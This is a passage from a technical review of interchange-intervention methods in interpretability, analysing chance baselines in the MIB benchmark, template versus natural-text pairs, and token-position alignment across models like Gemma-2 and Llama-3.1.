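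This holds only if the three kinds of pair are weighted exactly equally. In Gemma-2 2B, filtering out the questions the model got wrong left 50 pairs that changed only the position, 35 that changed only the labels and 37 that changed both. The benchmark averages the three kinds equally, whereas pooling the 122 pairs would lower the no-change score to 29 percent.

Swapping a random subspace doesn't always have the same effect as making no swap. For the answer label, the prediction changes in all three kinds of pair, so the no-change score should be close to zero. Random subspaces still averaged between 7 and 19 percent, probably because they contained half of all dimensions, and swapping that much of a vector can change the output even when the directions are random.

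### MIB's version of RAVEL

Mueller and colleagues took the city questions from RAVEL and kept three attributes: country, continent and language. They build the pairs as follows:

- Half of the sources ask for a different attribute from the base, and the other half are Wikipedia sentences containing the city.
- Half of the bases ask for the attribute under intervention, and the other half ask for one of the other two.

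The first kind of source helps to catch an intervention that just copies the source's answer. If the base is a prompt for the continent of Paris and the source is "People in Tokyo speak", copying gives "Japanese", which is wrong whether or not the base's answer should change. A Wikipedia sentence isn't a prompt for any attribute, so it has no such answer to copy.

The score for making no intervention depends on how many base questions ask about an attribute other than the one being targeted. When half of them do, making no intervention gives the right answer on that half and scores about 50 percent. A swap that transfers everything about the city is right on the other half, so it also scores about 50 percent.

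The table gives the results in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer's result in brackets. The DAS, sparse autoencoder and whole-state figures come from Mueller and colleagues, and the random-subspace figures from Muratore and Mathis.

| Model and attribute | DAS | Sparse autoencoder | Whole-state patching | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 75 (85) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) | 61 (62) |
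| Gemma-2, country | 57 (67) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) | 50 (51) |
| Gemma-2, language | 62 (70) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) | 55 (55) |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 75 (83) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) | 62 (62) |
| Llama-3.1, country | 58 (64) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) | 51 (51) |
| Llama-3.1, language | 63 (70) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) | 56 (57) |

The random scores match the arithmetic for country but exceed it for language and continent. This would happen if some pairs had the same value in both inputs. RAVEL has 6 continents, 158 countries and 159 languages, so two cities are more likely to share a continent than a country. Many cities also share a language, such as English or Spanish. If a fraction c of the pairs that ask for the intervened attribute have the same value in both inputs, the no-change score becomes 50 + 50c percent. A score of 62 would mean that about 24 percent of those pairs share a continent. This explanation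 is inferred from the scores and could be checked by counting those pairs in the data set.

On continent, whole-state patching reaches 62 percent at its best layer in both models, the same as the random score, so its best result may come from a layer where the swap has little effect. The sparse autoencoder does no better than a random subspace on language in Llama-3.1. DAS does better than random in every row. In Gemma-2, its best score is 18 points higher for continent than for country, but the random score is also 11 points higher for continent.

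DAS's performance also depended on the type of source. For the country attribute in Gemma-2, it did well in layers 18 and 19 when the sources were prompts for another attribute, and generally less well when they were Wikipedia sentences.

### MIB's carry pairs

MIB's description of its carry pairs is contradictory. According to the main text, half the sources are random and the other half "do not change the carry-the-one variable". But in its example of the second kind, the base is 17+75 and the source is 11+71. The ones digits sum to 12 in the base and 2 in the source, so the carry changes from 1 to 0. The same passage also says these pairs always require a change in the output.

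Mueller and colleagues resolve the contradiction in the appendix, where they explain that these sources introduce a carry when the base has none and remove it when the base has one. So every pair in the second half of the set changes the carry. Their example, which pairs 27+64 with 21+60, follows this rule.

For random pairs, assume that the ones digits are uniform. Of the 100 possible combinations of two digits, 45 produce a carry. Two random sums agree on the carry with probability

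0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505

An intervention that changes nothing gives the right answer on about half of the random pairs and on none of the others, so it scores about 25 percent on the full set. Muratore and Mathis found 26 percent for random subspaces in both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. That result does not match the 75 percent or so expected if the second kind of pair really left the carry unchanged, or the 50 percent or so expected if the evaluation used only random sources, as another line of the appendix might suggest.

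The arithmetic results also differ between versions of the MIB paper. The 65 and 44 percent figures for the carry come from the latest preprint version, which Muratore and Mathis could reproduce from the released code. They report that the conference version differs from it only in the arithmetic results. When they wrote, the official leaderboard had no arithmetic entry.

The 44 percent in Gemma-2 is well above 25 percent, although Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as chance. It still isn't good evidence of a carry. A swap that copied the source's own answer would be right on the matched half and rarely right on the random half, for a total of about 50 percent. Partial copying could therefore explain both the 44 percent and the 45 percent that whole-state patching reached in Llama-3.1.

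The best DAS score in Llama-3.1, 65 percent, is higher than copying the answer alone would give. But that score is an average, which could come from 100 percent on matched pairs and 30 on random ones, from 80 and 50, or from 65 on both. In the first two cases, the random pairs would provide no evidence for a carry, since leaving the model unchanged already scores about 50 percent on them. The third case is unlikely because the search failed on random sources.

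### Unbalanced values and answers

A set with the right number of changing and unchanging pairs can still be unbalanced in other ways. For example, a swap might damage the carry, so that the model adds without carrying, whatever the source. The table shows the cases in which this would give the predicted answer. The shares apply to random pairs and come from the same arithmetic as before.

| Carry in base | Carry in source | Share of random pairs | No effect | Damaged carry | Transferred carry |
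|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | right | right | right |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | wrong | wrong | right |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | 1 | 20% | right | wrong | right |

Damage would score 55 percent on random pairs and about 45 percent on matched pairs if the bases had carries at the same rate. The average is 50 percent, twice the no-change score, even though the source's carry had no influence on the output. Damage would be right on 90 percent of the pairs that should change if 90 percent of them went from a carry to no carry. Using equal numbers in each direction lowers this to 50 percent, and scoring the directions separately shows that damage is right only on pairs that go from a carry to no carry.

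A similar problem can arise when bases and sources are different kinds of text. If every base is a question and every source is a Wikipedia sentence, some of the difference between their states is the same for every pair. A subspace containing this common difference could push the model toward one answer regardless of the source's value. If most of the source cities are in Asia, a constant push toward "Asia" would score well. If six continents were equally common among the predicted answers, that push could be right on only one in six of the pairs that should change.

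Balanced values can still produce unbalanced answers. In MIB's indirect object task, reversing the position signal changes which name the language model should prefer for two of the three kinds of source. Reversing the name signal weakens the preference but never changes the preferred name. Without any intervention, the exact-match score should therefore be 33 percent for position and 100 percent for name, which is what Muratore and Mathis found. In their reproduction, DAS scored 98.8 percent for name, slightly below the score without intervention.

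The squared error that MIB uses for this task is more informative. For name, it averaged 5.39 with no change, 3.69 with a random subspace and 2.93 with the reproduced DAS. That 2.93 is considerably worse than the 2.08 that Mueller and colleagues published, which Muratore and Mathis could not reproduce. For position, the errors were 16.19, 5.87 and 2.27, a much clearer improvement.

### Reporting each kind of pair separately

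Muratore and Mathis give separate scores for option position in Gemma-2, using 16 directions at layer 17. They compare DAS with two versions of their own method, which take training targets from the language model's output instead of from a causal model. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs, except those in the last row, which follow from how the pairs were constructed.

| Training target | Only position differs | Only labels differ | Both differ | Average |
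|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model's answer (DAS) | 100 | 89.5 | 85.6 | 91.7 |
| Language model's probabilities | 100 | 91.4 | 79.3 | 90.2 |
| Language model's top answer | 100 | 81.0 | 84.7 | 88.6 |
| No swap | 0 | 100 | 0 | 33.3 |

The averages for the three trained subspaces differ by about 3 points, but their scores on label-only pairs differ by more than 10. The answer should stay the same on those pairs, so each error is a correct answer that the swap made wrong. Swapping the subspace trained on the model's top answer caused such errors on 19 percent of the label-only pairs. If an experiment needs to leave unrelated behavior unchanged, these errors matter more than the small difference in averages.

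The wrong answers are worth reporting too. On 44 pairs that differed in both position and labels, the model with DAS gave the base's label at the source's position 77 percent of the time. It gave the source's label 5 percent of the time, against 7 percent with no swap, so there is little sign that DAS copied the label. With whole-state patching, the model gave the source's label 14 percent of the time.

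For RAVEL, separate reporting means giving Cause and Iso for each attribute, along with the share of pairs whose base and source happen to have the same value. A Disentangle score of 50 percent could come from a swap that never changes anything, one that transfers every attribute, or one that succeeds half the time on both tests. For the carry, separate reporting means dividing the results by whether the source was random or matched, then by the carry in the base and source.

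Splitting the results leaves fewer pairs behind each score. In the multiple-choice comparison, one pair accounts for about 0.8 points of the pooled score but 2.7 points of the score for the 37 pairs that changed both position and labels. The gap there between 85.6 and 79.3 percent amounts to only two or three pairs. Researchers who plan to report separate scores should choose a sample size for each kind of pair, counted after filtering, rather than for the whole set.

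## Templates and natural text

Scoring each kind of pair separately requires many pairs of each kind, so most researchers generate sentences from a template rather than write thousands by hand. A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills from word lists. Templates let researchers control what differs between base and source. But the generated sentences are much more alike than ordinary text, so a result may hold only for sentences of that form.

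### How a template produces a pair

A template consists of a sentence frame, slots in the frame, a list of fillers for each slot, and a rule that computes the label from the fillers. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, used this format for 29 tasks on English grammar. One of them tests whether a verb agrees with its subject, and its frame is

The [subject] [preposition] the [other noun] → [verb]

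A program builds each pair as follows:

1. Pick a type for the base, singular or plural, and give the source the other type.
2. Fill the subject slot of each sentence with a noun of its type.
3. Pick one preposition and one other noun, and use them in both sentences.
4. Label each sentence with a verb of its type.

A template can give the base "The author near the senators", with the label "is", and the source "The authors near the senators", with the label "are". After a successful swap, the model should continue the base with "are".

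A template can produce many pairs from short word lists. Ten singular subjects, ten plural subjects, five prepositions and ten other nouns give 10 × 10 × 5 × 10 = 5,000 combinations. Arora and colleagues needed templates because 28 of their tasks come from SyntaxGym, an older collection with fewer than 50 items per test, which is too few to train on. Templates gave them 400 pairs per task for training and another 100 for evaluation.

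SyntaxGym also contains ungrammatical sentences, such as "The author near the senators are good", because it tests whether a model assigns them higher surprisal than the correct versions. CausalGym keeps only the grammatical ones, since it is meant to find how the model uses the noun to choose the right verb. Arora and colleagues also removed by hand any fillers that would have made a sentence's grammaticality doubtful.

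### What templates secure

The rule supplies every label, so nobody has to annotate the sentences. Because the frame also fixes the order of the parts, the researcher can swap the state at the end of the subject in every sentence and average the results.

Arora and colleagues used this to trace negation through Pythia-1B, an open language model. For example, "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" calls for "any" as the next word, while the same sentence beginning with "The" calls for "some". Swaps had their effect at "that" in the early layers, at "has" in the middle layers and at the main verb in the later layers. Unrelated sentences don't share a set of positions, so such averages can't be computed for them.

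Templates also limit what differs between the inputs. In the agreement pair, "senators" is plural in both sentences, so if the verb changes after the swap, the number of that noun can't be the cause.

In CausalGym, the expected answer is always the source's own answer, so the pairs can't distinguish a representation of the subject's number from a representation of the verb already selected. The sampling rule causes this limitation, and a different rule could avoid it, as MIB's addition and multiple-choice templates show.

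### What can go wrong with a template

A learned subspace may fit the template instead of the variable. Arora and colleagues found a route for negation through the words "that" and "has", but many negated sentences contain neither word. The model must handle those sentences some other way, so a direction trained at "that" may not work on them.

A control experiment in CausalGym shows that a narrow set of sentences does little to constrain DAS. Arora and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words, "dog" for one type and "give" for the other, and retrained. They measured how far each swap moved the log odds from the base's label toward the source's. On the real tasks in Pythia-1B, DAS averaged 10.74, while a linear probe, a classifier trained only to read the type from the hidden state, averaged 3.66. After they subtracted the effect on the arbitrary labels, DAS averaged 3.34 and the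 probe 4.24. They conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

The fillers can also introduce confounds. In the example with "No" and "The", negation always coincides with one particular word, so a direction that encodes the identity of "No" would score as well as one that encodes negation. Adding "Neither athlete" would help separate the two. Most English plurals end in "s", so a list of subjects should include some that don't, such as "children". If every Asian city in a list were a capital and no European city were, a subspace that encodes whether a city is a capital could be mistaken for one that encodes its continent, and testing more pairs from the same list wouldn't reveal the mistake.

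### Editing sentences from a corpus

One alternative is to take real sentences and change only the variable. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) did this for gender and number in Spanish in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*. They used two collections of sentences annotated with dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Their program changes a noun's gender or number, then follows the tree to change the articles and adjectives that must agree with it. For example, "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The second "el" stays because it belongs to "código".

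A native speaker checked 100 edited sentences and judged 73 percent of them correct, including 76 percent of the gender edits and 70 percent of the number edits. A carefully checked template would avoid the mistakes in the other 27 percent. Some grammatically correct edits are also odd in meaning, such as changing "woman" to "man" in a sentence about giving birth to six babies. Amini and colleagues want such cases because they break the usual link between grammatical gender and content.

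In natural text, other content tends to accompany one gender, which is a good reason to edit sentences instead of matching unrelated ones. Classifiers trained to predict gender from the representation of a whole sentence were right more than 90 percent of the time on the original text. When Amini and colleagues added the edited copies, accuracy fell to about 60 percent, close to chance. The classifiers had mostly been using that other content, which would also differ between a base and source drawn at random from a corpus.

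To compare their sentences with templates, Amini and colleagues computed the average difference between the hidden vectors of the two versions:

d = average of (h_masculine − h_feminine)

Multilingual BERT gave similar directions for d in the two corpora but a quite different one in a template data set. A swap adds only part of the difference between the two states, so a subspace trained on template sentences may miss what changes in ordinary text. Amini and colleagues did not test this with swaps, and their template set was unusual. They machine-translated English sentences about people in various occupations, with "handsome" or "pretty" added to force the right gender. The subject matter and the added adjectives could explain some of the mismatch.

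Corpus edits also inherit the imbalance of the corpus. One of the two collections has 1,029 masculine examples and 203 feminine ones. Adding a gender-swapped copy of each balances the set, but 84 percent of the feminine sentences are then edits, compared with 16 percent of the masculine ones. Since many edits contain mistakes, a clumsy sentence is more likely to be feminine, and a subspace meant to capture gender could also capture clumsiness. Sampling equal numbers of originals of each gender before editing would remove the correlation.

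### Edits written by people

A dependency tree provides enough information to change grammatical gender, but not to turn a complaint about slow service into praise. For CEBaB, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked people to edit restaurant reviews, changing what each review conveys about one aspect, such as the food or the service, while leaving the other aspects unchanged. For example, a writer might change "Great pasta, but we waited an hour" to "Great pasta, and it came at once".

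Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used these reviews in *Causal Proxy Models*. They trained a copy of a sentiment classifier so that one part of its hidden state would control the effect of one aspect. The base was an original review. The source was another review with the desired value for that aspect, and could be an ordinary review about a different meal. The target for the swap was the original classifier's output on the human edit of the base.

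Because this training changes the network, success shows that the copy has the desired structure, which the original classifier may lack. The edited reviews could also serve as source inputs for an unmodified model, but they are expensive to collect. A writer who changes what a review says about the service may also make the whole review sound warmer, and edited reviews often differ in length from the originals.

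### Real questions in a fixed format

Some variables are part of a text's format, so a researcher can change them without rewriting its content. MIB does this with the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of grade-school science exam questions. One question is how a tiger gets its stripes, and the four answer choices are its environment, its food, its offspring and its parents. The sources differ from the base only in the order of the answers, their labels or both, as in MIB's synthetic questions about colors.

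Mueller and colleagues left out content changes for ARC because its questions share no token-level template. In the synthetic questions, a program can replace "pink" with "yellow" wherever it appears, but making an equivalent change to an ARC question about tigers requires some knowledge of biology.

The table compares DAS on the easier part of ARC with DAS on the synthetic questions. Scores are IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

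| Language model and variable | Science questions | Synthetic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, position | 76 (88) | 77 (93) |
| Llama-3.1 8B, position | 74 (84) | 77 (91) |
| Gemma-2 2B, label | 88 (94) | 95 (97) |
| Llama-3.1 8B, label | 88 (99) | 94 (100) |

The scores are somewhat lower on real questions but still far above 33 percent, the score for position if the state were left unchanged. DAS can therefore find a subspace for the answer's position in questions that were not written for interpretability experiments.

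The size of the gap is hard to interpret because DAS was trained more on the science questions. The science set has 2,251 training questions and the synthetic set has 110. Based on the batch sizes and numbers of passes that Mueller and colleagues list, DAS made roughly 375 updates on the science questions in Gemma-2 and 560 in Llama-3.1, but fewer than 40 on the synthetic ones. The extra training should favor the science questions, so the effect of natural content could be larger than the table suggests.

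However, the science questions are harder. Gemma-2 answered 79 percent of them correctly in their original form and 55 percent with both the order and the letters changed, compared with 100 and 74 percent for the synthetic questions. MIB's filtering limits the scores to questions that each model answers correctly. The synthetic test set is also small. Gemma-2 has about 120 pairs left after filtering, so a score near 90 percent has a standard error of almost 3 points, and much of the 5-point gap for position could be noise.

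Mueller and colleagues trained one subspace on the questions about colored objects and another on the science questions, so their results don't show whether the first subspace would work on the science questions. Checking this would be a stronger test of the template. Both sets also have the same layout, with a question, four labeled options and the word "Answer", so only the content of the science questions is natural. This design wouldn't help with a variable that depends on the content, such as a city's continent.

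### Generating pairs automatically

Software can automate some of this work. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a library that can turn an existing data set into pairs. If the data set already contains two suitable versions of each example, the researcher writes a template whose slots refer to columns of the data. Otherwise, the library can create the second version by editing the first. Three of its main editing methods should change the answer:

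- replace a named entity with another of the same type, such as one city with another
- replace a content word with another of the same part of speech
- exchange the roles of subject and object, as in "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog"

Two others, which paraphrase the text or add an irrelevant sentence, should leave the answer alone.

Before the main computation, the library checks whether the data set is suitable and grades it green, yellow or red. It tests, among other things, whether the two inputs have the same number of tokens, whether the answer is a single token, whether the model answers correctly often enough, whether the classes are balanced and whether any pairs repeat. By default, it drops pairs of unequal length. Researchers can add checks on whether the label is consistent with the edit and how much the meaning has changed.

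Seth and colleagues designed these checks for finding circuits, where it is often enough for the two inputs to have different answers. That is not enough to test a causal variable. For example, replacing Paris with Tokyo changes the country, continent and language together, and none of the listed checks would show which of these a swap had transferred. A researcher could generate pairs this way but would need a causal model to choose the base question and compute its label, even with a green grade.

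### Changing a variable also changes the wording

Even in natural text, researchers can't change a variable without changing some words. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) call this a compound treatment in *Compared to What?*, using a term from causal inference for an intervention that makes several changes at once. Suppose a researcher changes the patient in a medical question from male to female, and the model gives a different diagnosis. The model may have responded to the patient's gender, or it may be so sensitive to wording that many small edits would have changed its answer.

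Yang and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9 percent of the answers, while paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1 percent. The difference is about seven questions and isn't statistically significant.

They propose comparing every targeted edit with a harmless one. Their main baseline is a paraphrase that changes about the same fraction of tokens as the targeted edit. A simpler baseline adds a fixed, irrelevant sentence, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment". Matching the size of the edit matters because when they increased the share of paraphrased tokens from 5 to 60 percent, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6 to 14 percent.

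Using these baselines, Yang and colleagues reexamined an earlier study in which language models had seemed sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and all 5 concerned colorful language in the smaller of two Llama models. Random variation in the answers to a repeated prompt was not an adequate substitute for a paraphrase baseline. The effect of the edit exceeded that variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with the effects of paraphrasing.

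The method can still detect real effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87 percent of the smaller model's answers and 96 percent of the larger one's. In a test with short biographies, changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the log odds of "professor" against "nurse" by about 0.5, though it rarely changed the model's final choice. But the medical samples were small, and a paraphrase may alter the meaning slightly, which would make the comparison too strict. Failure to beat the baseline therefore doesn't prove that gender has no effect.

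### From prompt edits to internal swaps

Yang and colleagues edited prompts rather than replacing internal states, so their percentages are not estimates of error in interchange interventions. But interchange interventions have the same underlying problem, because the source differs from the base in wording as well as in the variable. A swap may transfer some of the difference in wording or disturb the model.

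How much this inflates the IIA depends on the number of possible answers. In their main comparisons, Yang and colleagues count any change of answer, whereas IIA counts only the answer that the causal model predicts. Suppose a swap disturbs the model enough to change 15 percent of its answers at random. With only two possible answers, every change produces the other one, which adds 15 percentage points to the score on pairs that should change. With four equally likely options, a third of the changes would match the prediction, adding 5 points. In an addition task, a random change from 42 would rarely land on the predicted sum, such as 32. The choice between "is" and "are" in CausalGym is therefore much more vulnerable to this problem than the sums in MIB.

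Systematic confusion between the variable and its wording is more serious. If the source always expresses each value of the variable with the same word, a site that carries only the word can produce the predicted answer every time, however many answers are possible. Random disturbance would not explain this result, and a paraphrase baseline might not reveal the error.

The closest equivalent of the paraphrase baseline is a source with the same value of the variable as the base but different wording. For "The author near the senators", the source could be "The writer close to the senators". Swapping the subject's number should leave the answer at "is", so any change points to a disturbance or to other information in the swapped part. To match the size of the intervention, the researcher could compare how far the two kinds of source move the hidden state, since the number of changed tokens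 may be a poor guide to what happens at one site. Yang and colleagues' results don't show how large this baseline would be, and it will probably differ between a whole-state swap and a swap of a few directions.

### Using several templates

Another response to compound treatments is to express the same variable in several ways and check that the effect remains stable. Yang and colleagues mention this approach but don't pursue it. Researchers can do this with several templates while still controlling the labels and positions. In the agreement task, for example, they could add "The author that the senators admired" and "The author who wrote to the senators" to the original frame. RAVEL goes further by using Wikipedia sentences as source inputs, where they need no labels of their own.

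If base and source always share a frame, the subspace never has to work across different frames. Drawing the two frames independently introduces pairs whose frames differ. With six frames, 30 of the 36 ordered combinations use two different frames. The choice of frame must not depend on the value of the variable, because the frame would then give information about the answer.

Holding some templates out of training shows whether the subspace also works on templates that weren't used to select it. For indirect object identification, MIB splits its 43 templates into four groups, one for training, one for validation and two for testing. It splits the 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places the same way, so a subspace can't do well on the test sets merely because it fits particular fillers from training.

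The choice of held-out templates determines how demanding the test is. MIB's six addition templates include "How much is 17 plus 25?", "What is 17 plus 25?" and the bare "17 + 25 =". The first two use almost the same words, so if a subspace is trained on the first, holding out the bare sum tests whether the subspace depends on the wording better than holding out the second does.

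## Matching token positions between the two inputs

A template fixes the order of the words in a sentence, but not the number of tokens in each word. "Paris" may be one token where "Vienna" is two, "Vie" and "nna". If the base is "Vienna is in" and the source is "Paris is in", the second position holds the end of the city's name in the base and the word "is" in the source. Copying the source's state at that position into the base would replace the state for part of the city's name with the state for a verb. Positions also shift when the wording differs. If the source is "I love Paris", the city comes third. Every swap therefore needs a rule for which source position supplies the state for which base position.

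### What a position can contain

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "Vienna is a city in the country of", the state at "nna" can encode facts about Vienna, but it can't depend on which attribute the sentence is about, because the word "country" comes later. The state at "Vie" would be the same for any other name that began with this token. The last token of a name is the first position whose state can depend on the whole name, so researchers usually swap states there.

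Because of the mask, two prompts that begin with the same tokens have identical states at those positions in every layer, so swapping those states has no effect. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore leaves out the system prompt, the fixed text that opens a chat.

The last token of the prompt is the only position that can draw on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from it. Every prompt has a last token, so these positions can always be matched. But what a swap there can test depends on the layer. Suppose both prompts end in "in". Before the first layer, the two states hold little more than that word, so swapping them changes almost nothing. In the middle layers, information about the city may have reached this position, but later layers can still read the base's city from the earlier token "nna", which the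 swap didn't change. Only a swap after the last layer rules this out. A failed swap at the last token in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the variable.

Garg and Beck (2026) measured this movement in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, using a ten-layer model that they trained to continue number sequences. They corrupted some of the numbers and then restored the clean states at selected positions. At layer 0, restoring a corrupted position changed the score of the correct answer about 20 times as much as restoring a clean one. By layers 3 and 4, restoring clean positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers almost all of the effect came from the final position. The pretrained language models they tested showed a similar shift.

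### Equal token counts

The strictest rule keeps only pairs in which corresponding words occupy the same token positions. Equal total length doesn't guarantee this. If the subject is one token in the base and two in the source, while a later noun is two tokens in the base and one in the source, the totals match but every word between them is off by one position. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026), which uses sentences about subject-verb agreement, therefore requires identical token offsets at all five word boundaries.

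Some researchers match token positions by writing prompts of equal length or by padding the shorter one. For *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) wrote one set of prompts about short-term and long-term goals, each 34 tokens long. *StateSwap* (2026) puts two different instructions before the same multiple-choice question and adds padding tokens to the front of the shorter instruction. The token whose state it swaps comes after the question, so it has the same index in both prompts. The words inside the instructions do not line up, but that would matter only for a swap at one of those words.

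When the two inputs have equal lengths, a researcher can also swap every position of a layer at once. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this reproduces the source's output exactly if the inputs also have aligned positions and the same padding. The later layers compute the output from the swapped layer's states, the position indices and the attention mask. The swap replaces all the states, and the indices and mask already match, so the later layers compute the same output as in the source run. If the lengths differ, some states have no counterpart or end up at different indices, and the guarantee no longer holds.

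Such a swap succeeds at every layer, so it can't show where a variable is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call it uninformative for the residual stream and swap only the last token before the model's choice. The uninformative swap can still be used to test the code. Swapping the last token at the last layer can be used for this too, and it works even when the inputs differ in length.

Swapping only some positions in a layer can have less predictable effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz used two movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as swapping the whole layer. In Pythia-410m, on similar reviews, swapping both words at layers 14 and 15 moved the answer about 20 percent further than replacing the entire input. A run that mixes states from two inputs can therefore give a more extreme answer than either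 input alone.

### What discarding unequal pairs removes

Discarding pairs based on token length partly selects for frequent words, because tokenizers tend to give frequent strings a single token. For indirect object identification, Mueller and colleagues accept only first names that take one token in every model they test, which excludes many rarer names. An agreement task with strict alignment excludes nouns whose plurals need an extra token.

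Suppose 40 percent of the cities in a list have one token, 40 percent have two and 20 percent have three. Two random cities have the same length with probability

0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36

The rule discards 64 percent of the pairs, and three-token cities fall from 20 percent of the sample to 11 percent.

A more serious problem arises when the number of tokens in a name is related to the variable under test. For example, a list might contain equal numbers of European and Asian cities, where 80 percent of the European names and 40 percent of the Asian names have one token, and the rest have two.

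| Continents in the pair | Share of random pairs | Share of these kept | Share of the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both European | 25% | 68% | 33% |
| Both Asian | 25% | 52% | 25% |
| One of each | 50% | 44% | 42% |

The rule removes more of the pairs in which the continent should change. This unintended imbalance raises the no-change score for questions about the continent from 50 to 58 percent. Researchers can detect it by counting the discarded pairs separately for each combination of values. They can prevent it by fixing how many pairs of each combination they want and then drawing a source of the right length for each base, although this does not bring back the rare names.

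Requiring token positions to match sometimes excludes a whole type of input. Garg and Beck corrupted ordinary text by deleting words, replacing them, scrambling their letters or inserting irrelevant sentences. In the pretrained models, they could swap states only for replaced and scrambled words, because deletions and insertions break the alignment. They therefore have no direct evidence that their account of how information moves in these models holds for deletions, which were among the most damaging corruptions.

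*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* reports how many pairs remained after each stage of selection, from 1,984 at the start to 252 at the end. Besides alignment, the stages tested whether the model answered correctly and whether a reconstruction of its states preserved the answer, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of alignment alone.

### Positions named by role

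Researchers can avoid most of this loss if they name a position by its role in the sentence. "The last token of the city's name" is "nna" in one input and "Paris" in the other. Mueller and colleagues point out that even simple tasks need something like this, because the label of the correct option in a multiple-choice question moves whenever the question gets longer. In MIB, the candidate positions for multiple choice are this label and the last token of the prompt. The city-attributes task replaces the label with the last token of the city's name, and the addition task replaces it with the last token of the second number.

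Matching tokens by role works only if the model stores the variable at the token with that role. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that information about an entity isn't always at its last token, though researchers widely assume it is. Also, if "Vienna" in the base is split into "Vie" and "nna", swapping the activation at "nna" leaves the one at "Vie" in place, and later positions can still read it. If the first token already narrows the name down to a few cities, information about the base's city may survive the swap.

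Some roles, such as the label of the correct option, can be located only by knowing the answer. Swapping at that label always overwrites the one the model would otherwise have chosen, so any damage from the swap is likely to make the model less likely to choose that option in particular. This shouldn't produce the predicted answer consistently, but with four options it could do so more often than damage at an unrelated token.

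Roles also let researchers average over sentences of different lengths. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, study prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". They group the positions into those before, at and after the word, and make sure that the letter always comes before the word. Within each group, they weight each effect by its own size:

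weighted mean = sum of |s| × s / sum of |s|

The weighted mean keeps many near-zero effects from hiding a strong one, but it doesn't show how rare the strong one is. If one position has an effect of 0.8 and nine have none, the weighted mean is 0.8 and the ordinary mean is 0.08. A reader needs both numbers to tell whether the effect occurs at one position or throughout the region.

### How models split numbers

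GPT-2 and Llama-3.1 tokenize a two-digit number as one token, while Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 split it into digits. The last token of the second number in 17+25 is therefore "25" in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1 but "5" in Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2.

The last token of the prompt isn't equivalent either. Llama-3.1 has to produce the whole answer, 42, from this position. Gemma-2 produces only the "4" there and computes the "2" one position later, with the "4" as part of its input. Similarly, removing the carry from 57+66 should change the answer from 123 to 113, which changes the single output token in Llama-3.1 but the second of three output tokens in Gemma-2. Gemma-2 produces that second digit at a position after the swapped one, so the swap can affect it only through attention.

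Mueller and colleagues let the models that split numbers generate as many tokens as the correct answer has, and then require all the digits to match. They think tokenization probably explains why Llama-3.1 did better on the carry. If so, the gap between 65 and 44 percent is weak evidence about which model is more likely to have a carry variable, because the two searches covered different sites and output steps. Putting spaces between the digits might make the inputs more comparable, but models see sums in that format less often and may handle them differently.

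The problem also affects other comparisons between models. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary of features for several language models, notes that "1989" may be one token in one model and "198" and "9" in another. It goes through the tokens of four models in parallel and compares their states only at the last token of each matched stretch of text. These positions made up 91 to 93 percent of each model's tokens. All the models have processed the same text at each compared position, but the method would still match the "5" in Gemma-2 with the "25" in Llama-3.1.

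### Searching over several positions

When several roles are plausible, researchers can try them all. MIB does this for most of its tasks and keeps the better position at each layer, as in the multiple-choice results. The search fails if none of the candidate positions holds the variable, or if the variable is spread over several positions and the model can recover it from the others when only one changes.

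Trying more sites also makes a high score more likely by chance. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 layers, so two positions per layer give 64 sites. Suppose the true score at every site is 50 percent and the test set has 100 pairs, which gives each measured score a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 64 scores would average about 62 percent, or about 54 percent with 1,000 pairs. The real inflation is probably smaller, because all the sites use the same pairs and neighboring layers have similar states. Averaging over layers doesn't remove the inflation, because taking the better of two equally good positions adds almost 3 points at each layer in the 100-pair example.

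Rios-Sialer and colleagues face a related problem with significance tests, because they test 36 layers without correcting for the number of tests. In their 34-token prompts, they count an effect as significant if its 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero. If there were no effects, about two layers would still pass by chance for each type of component. They say most of their main effects are large enough to survive a correction, but they advise caution about the smaller ones.

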